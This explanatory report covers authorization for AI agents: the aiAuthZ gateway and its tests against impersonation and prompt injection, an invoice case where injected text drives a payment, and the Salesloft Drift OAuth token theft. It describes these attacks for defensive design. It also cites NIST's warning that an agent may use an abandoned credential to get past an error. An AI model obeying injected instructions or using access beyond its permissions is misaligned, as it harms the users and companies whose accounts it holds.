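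Each user shares a secret key with the gateway. The user's software signs every message with this key, covering the user's ID, the conversation, the message text, the time and a random number that works only once. By default, the gateway rejects a message if its timestamp is more than five minutes off, and it always rejects one it has seen before. The gateway ties each conversation to the sender of its first valid message and refuses messages from anyone else. When the agent calls a tool, it must include the ID of the latest verified message, which the gateway uses to determine whose rights to apply.

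Every user has one of four roles: owner, member, guest or system. The system role is for designated software identities with their own keys, such as a nightly payroll run. Under the default rules, only owners can use tools for shell commands, files and email. The rules can also restrict the contents of a call, for example which folders the agent may open or whom it may email.

The runtime, the software that runs the agent, connects to the gateway with its own token, which never represents a user. The runtime handles messages from everyone and all the documents the model reads. If its token carried the owner's rights, a guest's request would arrive with those rights too. Letting the runtime name the user it was acting for would be little better, because anyone who took control of it could make it name the owner. ServiceNow had this problem when it trusted an integration to identify the employee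 who was writing. Under Kodathala's design, the runtime can only refer to a message that a user has signed. With that design, the impostor who took over Ash, the OpenClaw agent, would have needed Chris's key as well as his display name.

The design assumes that users' software can sign messages. Discord doesn't sign messages with keys like these, so Chris would need extra software. If a program on the server held everyone's keys and signed whatever Discord passed on, the gateway would again depend on Discord's account IDs.

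### What the aiAuthZ tests measured

Kodathala, who built the gateway, tested it in several ways. The results depend heavily on which rule blocked the attack.

| Test | Result with the gateway | What blocked the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Eight attacks on 15 models | No dangerous call got through | A rule that non-owners may not use these tools |
| Nine cases based on *Agents of Chaos* | All nine blocked | The user's identity in five cases, limits on the call in four |
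| Banking tasks with injected text | All seven calls that would have helped the attacker blocked | A list of known payees |

In the first test, Kodathala ran each attack five times and counted the model as failing if it attempted the dangerous call even once. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused all eight attacks. Claude Opus 4.8, the most expensive model per test, refused four, and two models that completed the test refused only three. A separate safety classifier flagged only four of the eight, because the attacks were unauthorized actions phrased as ordinary requests. Kodathala acknowledges that the gateway's perfect score is weak evidence of its quality, because its rules already barred non-owners from the tools. The score does show that a company can get the same protection whichever model it uses.

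The comparison on the nine cases is better evidence for checking identity. A simplified system that checked only the contents of each call blocked four of them. In the other five, an impostor used a tool that the owner needs, so the system couldn't block the impostor without also blocking the owner. Another simplified system, which used only delegation tokens, blocked none, but this test is unfair because delegation tokens are meant to work alongside other rules. Kodathala also reimplemented the rival designs instead of running the original software.

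Identity made no difference in the banking test, because the injected text acted through a legitimate user's request. The list of known payees did all the work. There was also little to prevent, since neither of the two models completed an attacker's goal even without the gateway. The list had a cost, though. When there was no attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 100% to 80% because the gateway blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. (If one refusal lowered the score by 20 points, there were presumably only five such tasks.)

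The gateway protects only the tools that go through it. When Kodathala left two runtimes' own shell, file and web tools switched on, the model used those and never contacted the gateway. He offers a program that checks for this mistake and a network setup that lets the agent connect only to the gateway. His strongest remedy is to keep all passwords and keys on the gateway, so a tool that bypasses it has none to use.

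### One invoice request under three designs

Suppose an accounts manager asks an assistant only to summarise the week's invoices. A message in the inbox contains text that leads the assistant to request a payment to a stranger. Surapani and colleagues describe a similar case, in which the first agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the task was read-only.

| Design | What the payment service checks | Payment to the stranger |
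|---|---|---|
| Shared credential | Whether the assistant's account may pay | Succeeds |
| Token limited to the user's rights | Whether the manager may pay, and perhaps the assistant too | Succeeds if they may |
| Token limited to the task | Whether this task includes payments | Fails |

With a shared credential, the payment service sees an account that is allowed to make payments, and pays.

A token that names the manager and limits the assistant to her rights would stop the payment only if she weren't allowed to make it, and paying suppliers is part of her job. The intersection rule, which requires the assistant to have the right too, won't help if the assistant makes payments for her on other days. Her request would also pass aiAuthZ's role check, so aiAuthZ would need another rule, such as the list of known payees.

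A token limited to the task might let the assistant read this week's invoices for the next ten minutes. It doesn't include permission to pay, so the payment service rejects any payment request, even if nobody recognises the text in the message as malicious.

Deciding what a task includes is difficult because the manager typed a sentence, not a list of permissions. A language model could translate her sentence into limits, but Surapani and colleagues point out that the model would then be writing its own restrictions. A safer method is to set the limits before the agent reads any messages, perhaps with a "summarise invoices" button that always grants the same narrow permission. This is less flexible, since a request to summarise the invoices and pay the urgent ones would need a different button or another approval.

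The token also has to include the limits. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system records this correctly but then issues a token that gives the agent general permission to send mail. Even though the mail service checks the token properly, it would also deliver the summary to Bob. An OAuth standard for more detailed permissions can express limits like these, but the systems involved still need a shared vocabulary for them.

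Even a well-designed task limit doesn't prevent harm within the task. Suppose the message falsely states that a regular supplier has changed its bank account. The assistant includes the new number in its summary, as a good summary should, and the manager later pays the wrong account herself. All three designs allow this, because the assistant only read and summarised invoices. The payment service could still catch the mistake by comparing the number with the supplier's details on file, whoever requests the payment.

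### Chains of several agents

Suppose the manager's assistant passes the invoices to a checking agent at another company, which asks a third agent to look up a supplier. Each agent can prove its identity to the next. According to Otsuka and colleagues, OAuth handles the first step well, but no deployed protocol can prove at the third or fourth step which person authorized which agent to do what.

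Token exchange can record a chain of delegation by nesting "act" fields, but the authorization server signs the whole token, not each step. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)* warns that an attacker with several genuine tokens could combine steps from them into a chain that never happened.

Each agent should also pass on no more authority than it received. A company can enforce this among its own systems, but an outside company may define permissions differently and be unable to tell whether "verify invoice" is narrower than "read accounts". Surapani and colleagues rated a hypothetical workflow across two organisations against seven requirements, including attribution, revocation and audit, and found that it met none.

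Many companies can't follow these chains even within their own systems. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person across all their systems.

### Cancelling a task that has already started

If the manager cancels the invoice task halfway through, the assistant may still hold a working token. Jones and colleagues explain that an exchange does not closely link the old token to the new one, so revoking the manager's token doesn't necessarily revoke the assistant's. Short lifetimes limit the damage. The new token in their example lasts one minute, after which the assistant must ask again and the authorization server can refuse. But the standard also allows renewable tokens for work that continues after the user has left, and the system needs a separate way to cancel those.

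Even immediate revocation may come too late. Zhou and Zhang point out that cancelling an agent's credential doesn't cancel a payment request the bank has already received. If the connection fails before the bank replies, nobody knows whether the payment went through.

Ordinary software handles this by giving the payment a fixed reference number, so the bank can recognise a second attempt as a duplicate. An agent may instead respond to the failure by making a new plan, such as splitting the payment in two or using a different payment tool, and the bank would then see new requests. Software outside the model should therefore assign the reference number and hold back any new attempt until the bank confirms what happened to the first.

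### Actions that are harmful only in combination

Zhou and Zhang also describe a user who authorizes the purchase of one item. The user's agent delegates the job to two purchasing agents, each allowed to buy one. Both stay within their limits, but the user ends up with two items. A shared record can prevent this if each agent must reserve the item before buying it, and checking and reserving happen in a single step.

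The risk from combining information is harder to control. A personal assistant may be allowed to read its user's calendar, location, emails and contacts, and together these could reveal a relationship that none of them shows alone. A counter can't easily measure how much a set of facts reveals. Surapani and colleagues compared ten kinds of security mechanism and found none that limited such combinations to what the task requires. The best only partly addressed the problem, by tracking where information came from and where it went. A company could reduce the risk by giving the assistant fewer sources for each task, but much of an assistant's usefulness comes from combining sources.

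### Delays, repeated approvals and older systems

Surapani and colleagues estimate that fully checking the task, the chain of delegation and the source of the data for each call could take tens to hundreds of milliseconds, and a task may involve hundreds of calls. At 100 milliseconds each, 100 calls would add ten seconds. This seems tolerable for most office work, since the model calls in Kodathala's tests took between 1.1 and 12.5 seconds each. aiAuthZ's decisions took at most 0.03 milliseconds each, but that figure presumably excludes network time to the gateway. Simple rules like Kodathala's are also much faster to check than the fuller ones Surapani and colleagues have in mind.

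People's attention is probably the scarcer resource. If the assistant asks for approval of every call, the manager will soon approve without reading, or choose to approve all future calls. Surapani and colleagues suggest letting the assistant do low-risk reading without asking and reserving approval for actions such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. The request should show the amount, the recipient and which message prompted it, because "Allow this action?" gives the manager no way to notice the stranger's payment. Zhou and Zhang would also let one approval cover several calls that carry out the same decision.

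The approval request should also reach the right person. In the ServiceNow attack, the agent asked the impostor to approve the impostor's own request. Otsuka and colleagues describe an OAuth-related method that sends the approval request to a device the user registered earlier. This would have helped in the ServiceNow attack, although they doubt it can keep up with the number of requests autonomous agents make.

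Many older systems can't use any of these tokens because they accept only one account and password. Surapani and colleagues note that tool operators would bear much of the cost of updating these systems, while the benefits would go mostly to others. A company can instead put a gateway in front of the old system. The gateway checks who the user is and what the task allows, then logs in with the single account.

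For the salary database, the gateway would have to limit the query to the manager's eight rows, because the query would still reach the database as hr-reports. It would also have to record who asked, since the database's log couldn't show that. The company would need to change the password and store the new one only on the gateway, or an agent with a saved copy of the old one could bypass the gateway. The gateway would then hold the credentials for every system behind it, and Kodathala acknowledges that an attacker who takes over the gateway's machine defeats the design.

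## Salesloft Drift: stolen tokens and the management of non-human identities

A supplier that holds credentials for many companies is as attractive a target as a gateway that holds them for many systems. Salesloft, a maker of sales software, sells Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Many of these companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep customer records and support tickets, and Drift stored the OAuth tokens for these connections. In August 2025 someone used stolen Drift tokens to copy the companies' Salesforce data.

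Salesforce correctly recognised the tokens as Drift's but didn't check whether Drift was presenting them. The chat agent mattered because it had standing access to each customer's data. The attackers didn't have to trick it, and no published account attributes any part in the theft to its language model.

### From a GitHub account to customers' records

Salesloft hired Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, to investigate. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, downloaded code, added a guest user and set up workflows. The intruder then entered Drift's systems on Amazon's cloud and took the tokens. Salesloft doesn't explain how the intruder got into the GitHub account.

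| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March | The intrusion begins, according to Mandiant |
| 8 to 18 August | The thief uses Drift's tokens to copy data from Salesforce |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke those tokens |
| 23 August | The two companies notify Cloudflare, one of the affected customers |
| 28 August | Google warns that all tokens stored in Drift may be compromised |
| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline, until 16 September |

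Google's report on the case, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), concludes that the thief mainly wanted more credentials. After exporting the data, the thief searched it for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. People often paste such credentials into support tickets. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all and saw no sign of misuse.

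Salesloft at first said, wrongly, that the theft affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. Larsen and colleagues found that on 9 August the thief had also used tokens from Drift's email integration to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

The number of victims is uncertain. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations. Later reports sounded more definite. CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks* describes more than 700 Drift customers as targeted, while Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) says that thieves compromised the applications of more than 700. But CyberScoop includes Okta, an identity company, among the 700, although the thieves failed to get into Okta's data. CyberScoop also counted nearly 40 companies that had publicly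 said they were caught up in the attacks. The number that lost data is therefore probably between a few dozen and a little over 700. The FBI's September 2025 alert, *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft*, gives no count.

### Five days in Cloudflare's account

Cloudflare (2025) published the most detailed record of how the thief used a token. The thief first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account late on 12 August and listed its record types. Over the next two days, they ran a broad query on support cases, counted accounts and users, studied how Cloudflare's staff handled cases, and looked up Salesforce's request limits. On 17 August, the thief returned from a different internet address, exported the text of the support cases in just over three minutes, and deleted the export job to hide the theft. Cloudflare reconstructed the theft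 from the remaining logs.

Salesloft revoked the tokens three days later, but Cloudflare didn't learn that it was affected until 23 August. Zscaler, another security company, received its first alert from Salesforce about a week after the thefts ended. Zscaler revoked its token at once, but its security chief, Sam Curry, told CyberScoop that this "didn't really matter by that point".

### What each practice would have changed

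Security teams have a fairly standard set of practices for managing non-human identities. They would have had very different effects on this theft:

| Practice | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Binding credentials to a machine, network or key | Prevented it, unless the thief could also act from inside Drift's systems |
| Removing unused accounts | Prevented it at companies that had stopped using Drift |
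| Least privilege (only the access a task needs) | Reduced what the thief could take |
| Short-lived credentials | Shortened it, if the thief could not get new ones |
| An inventory of accounts and tokens | Shortened the response |
| A named owner for each account | Shortened the response |
| Monitoring of behaviour | Revealed it, and perhaps stopped it partway |

The evidence is strongest for binding credentials, because the thief also tried the token of Okta, another Drift customer. Okta had configured Salesforce to accept Drift's token only from a specified range of internet addresses. The thief was connecting from outside that range, so the attempts failed. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* calls this restriction the single most important control that prevented a breach. This account comes from Okta, which sells identity products, but the explanation is plausible because Salesloft published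 a list of the addresses that Drift's traffic should come from, and the known attacks came from other addresses.

Few companies had set up such a restriction. Okta writes that doing so "shouldn't be as hard as it sounds", because programs usually connect from fairly fixed addresses. But its security chief, David Bradbury, told CyberScoop that the work can take days or weeks of testing, and it depends on suppliers declaring their addresses and keeping the list up to date.

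The alternative is to bind a token to a private key, so that a copy of the token alone is useless. Bradbury thinks an OAuth extension that does this, Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), could have avoided the central problem in the Drift attacks. This is true if the thief got the tokens but not the keys. But the thief had been inside Drift's cloud systems, where Drift would also have needed to use the keys. Keeping the keys in hardware that doesn't release them would prevent copying, but an intruder who could run programs on Drift's machines might still use them there, and would be connecting from an approved address.

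Binding tokens to the app that receives them doesn't help if a company approves an app that thieves control. The FBI's alert describes another group that has stolen Salesforce data since October 2024 by phoning companies' support staff and posing as IT support. In some cases the callers persuaded an employee to approve their own app, often a modified version of a Salesforce data tool, and Salesforce then issued genuine tokens to it. A list of approved apps would work better, provided that Salesforce enforced it and employees couldn't add to it.

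Zscaler's experience shows the value of removing unused access. The company stopped using Drift in July, for reasons unrelated to security, but left its token active until the end of August to make sure that nothing still depended on it. The thief used the token in the meantime. Sophos (2025) reported that its subsidiary Secureworks had shut down its Drift account and all connected integrations in April, months before the thefts. Zscaler's caution was understandable, because deleting a credential can break a forgotten program that still needs it. But disabling the token in July, with the option of restoring it, would have revealed any remaining use just as well.

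Least privilege would have limited the damage at Cloudflare. The company used Drift so that visitors to its website could contact it, but Drift's credential could list every kind of record in the Salesforce account and export the text of old support cases. A contact form does not seem to need that much access, though some of Drift's sales features may have. The integration probably had more access than its job required, as agents on Google's cloud do by default. Cloudflare now recommends giving suppliers the minimum access they need and never an administrator account.

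Short-lived credentials would have helped less than people often assume. OAuth separates an access token, which typically expires soon, from a refresh token, which a program exchanges for new access tokens. The thief took both, according to The Hacker News. Even a one-hour token would have lasted long enough for a three-minute export.

Replacing the long-lived credentials regularly would have been more useful. After the theft, Cloudflare began changing the secrets for its integrations every week. If the thief already had Cloudflare's Drift token when the thefts began on 8 August, a weekly change would have cancelled it before the main export on 17 August. But Mandiant's timeline of the intrusion runs until 5 September, so the thief may have been able to return to Drift's systems and take the new token.

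An inventory of credentials, with a named owner for each, helps a company find out quickly what a compromised supplier could reach, although it would not have stopped anyone from using a valid token. Salesloft could revoke the OAuth tokens itself, but customers who had connected Drift to other services with API keys had to cancel those keys in each service themselves. A company without a list of its keys would have had to search for them. A named owner receives the warning and has the authority to act on it. Ownership isn't sufficient, though, since somebody at Zscaler evidently knew about the old token and had scheduled its removal.

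Monitoring mostly revealed the theft after it was over. It could have caught the theft earlier at Cloudflare, where more than four days passed between the first login and the main export. An alert for any use of Drift's credential from outside Drift's published IP addresses would have gone off on the first day. But a company that can set up such an alert can usually also block those connections, which is better because an alert still needs someone to read it. Cloudflare also notes that records of traffic between two outside suppliers can be hard to get.

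Security questionnaires for suppliers gave little protection. Curry told CyberScoop that Salesloft had passed Zscaler's questionnaire, and probably hundreds or thousands of others. Each Drift token opened only one customer's data, unlike ServiceNow's shared secret, but this gave limited protection because one supplier stored so many tokens and a thief could take them together.

Okta reports that from late October 2025 thieves also stole Salesforce tokens from Gainsight, another supplier of business software, and gained access to tokens for more than 200 organisations. Okta also used Gainsight and says the same controls protected it.

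### When the account belongs to an agent

An ordinary integration tends to do the same things every day. Okta points out that unusual access is much easier to detect when a program's network location and context are stable. AI agents are less predictable. NIST describes them as trying several routes to a goal, sometimes with tools or data that nobody expected them to use.

For example, the payroll run in the salary case reads the whole table once a month, so an investigator would notice if its account read the table at any other time. If an assistant used the same account to answer questions from everyone in the company, it might read eight rows for a sales manager and, a minute later, the whole table for the head of human resources. A thief who read the whole table would look much like the head of human resources. An alert strict enough to catch the thief would also go off for many legitimate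 requests, and staff would learn to ignore it.

Network addresses remain a useful signal for agents that run on a company's own servers. Such an agent may ask for different data every hour but still connect from the same addresses, so a rule about where its token may be used keeps working when a rule about normal queries fails. Address rules are harder to apply to agents on employees' laptops, which move between networks, or to agents that exist for only a few minutes on rented machines. Binding the token to a key is probably better for those agents.

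When one account serves many people, its log also can't show which of them requested a particular record. Delegation tokens would solve this, and would let a company cut off one user's access without disabling everyone else's.

Disabling a shared account can disrupt work for everyone who relies on it. As a precaution, Salesforce temporarily disconnected Salesloft's main sales software as well as Drift, although Salesloft says there was no sign of malicious activity in the main software. Salesloft's customers could keep working, but their activities stopped syncing to Salesforce and their sales forecasts became unavailable or out of date. A company whose staff all depend on one agent account would face a similar interruption if it revoked the account's credential, so it might hesitate to act on an uncertain warning. Separate accounts for separate tasks would make that decision easier.

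Forgotten credentials are also more dangerous around agents. NIST warns that an agent, even one with strictly limited permissions, may find an abandoned credential and use it to gain more access. This can happen without any theft. People might overlook an old token in a configuration file for years because they have no reason to open the file, but an agent trying to get past an error message might use it.

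NIST also points out that many agents run only briefly, and that their credentials should expire when the agents stop. In this respect, agents could be easier to manage than older integrations like Drift's, which had to stay connected all the time.

### Current guidance

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, released a top ten for non-human identities in 2025. The first three entries are improper offboarding (failing to remove accounts that nobody needs), leaked secrets, and vulnerable third-party identities. The Drift case involved all three: Zscaler's leftover token, the credentials in Cloudflare's support tickets, and the supplier itself. The list also covers excessive privileges, long-lived secrets, and the reuse of one identity for several purposes. It is a good checklist for ordinary integrations, but most of its entries concern how a company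 issues, stores and retires credentials, and an agent with a perfectly managed account could still act on instructions in a stranger's document.

NIST has finished one of its two pieces of work, the guidance on tokens. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025) came out as a draft for comment in December, and NIST (2026) announced the final guidelines on 15 September. According to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026), they advise government agencies and cloud providers on how to issue, verify and revoke tokens, including those used for API access. The cloud providers' role matters most for thefts like this one, because a customer can bind a token to a key only if the service that receives the token supports it.

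The work on agents is at a much earlier stage. In its February concept paper, NIST (2026) asked what new problems agents bring compared with other software, and which standards people already use for agents. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses. NIST has since published two blog posts on the subject, the second being *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), on 27 October. In mid-November the project was still collecting comments, according to *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, from NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the US government's current term for AI.) The centre had released a summary of the responses but was still asking whether it should build a demonstration or produce something else. Companies that want official, tested instructions for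 managing agent accounts will therefore have to wait.

NIST received other suggestions through a separate request for information on agent security. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) found a consensus that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but are incomplete for agents. Okta, Cloudflare, Ericsson and others wanted agents to have their own verifiable credentials, limited permissions and "machine-speed revocation". Several of these companies sell products that would meet such requirements, though that doesn't make the proposals wrong. Faster revocation alone would have achieved little in the Drift case, because most of the delay was in noticing the problem. Salesloft announced that it had detected the problem and revoked the Salesforce connections on the same day, 12 days after the thief first used the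 tokens and two days after the last known theft.

### How common such thefts are

Most figures on non-human identities come from companies that sell products to protect them. The ratio of 144 non-human identities to each human one, mentioned earlier, measures how many accounts exist, not how often attackers use them. Other surveys rely on security managers' reports of incidents or worries, which depend on what the managers have noticed and what they count as a non-human identity.

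SpyCloud, which sells protection against stolen credentials, claimed in September 2026 that non-human identities are the leading way in for attackers. Whether this is true depends heavily on how one counts, as the Drift case illustrates:

| What one counts | Result for the Drift case |
|---|---|
| Original break-ins | One, through a GitHub account, by an unexplained route |
| Companies that publicly said they were caught up in it | Nearly 40 |
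| Organisations potentially affected | More than 700 |

In the first row, the attackers might have got in with an employee's password, which would make this a human identity incident. In the others, they reached each customer's data through a non-human identity. A survey of companies might count the case hundreds of times, while a study of how attackers first break in might count it once or leave it out. The survey's results would also depend on whether it included failed attempts like the one on Okta. A percentage is hard to interpret unless the company that publishes it says whom it asked, what it asked, and which accounts and incidents it included.

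Some evidence comes from organisations with less commercial interest in the subject. NIST says that lost and misused long-lived tokens have been the root cause of many substantial incidents, but it doesn't give a number. The FBI's alert confirms the main facts of the Drift thefts. Google and Cloudflare published technical records that other companies could compare with their own logs, though both also sell security services. These sources establish that stolen tokens can expose many organisations at once, but they don't show what share of break-ins start this way or whether that share is rising.
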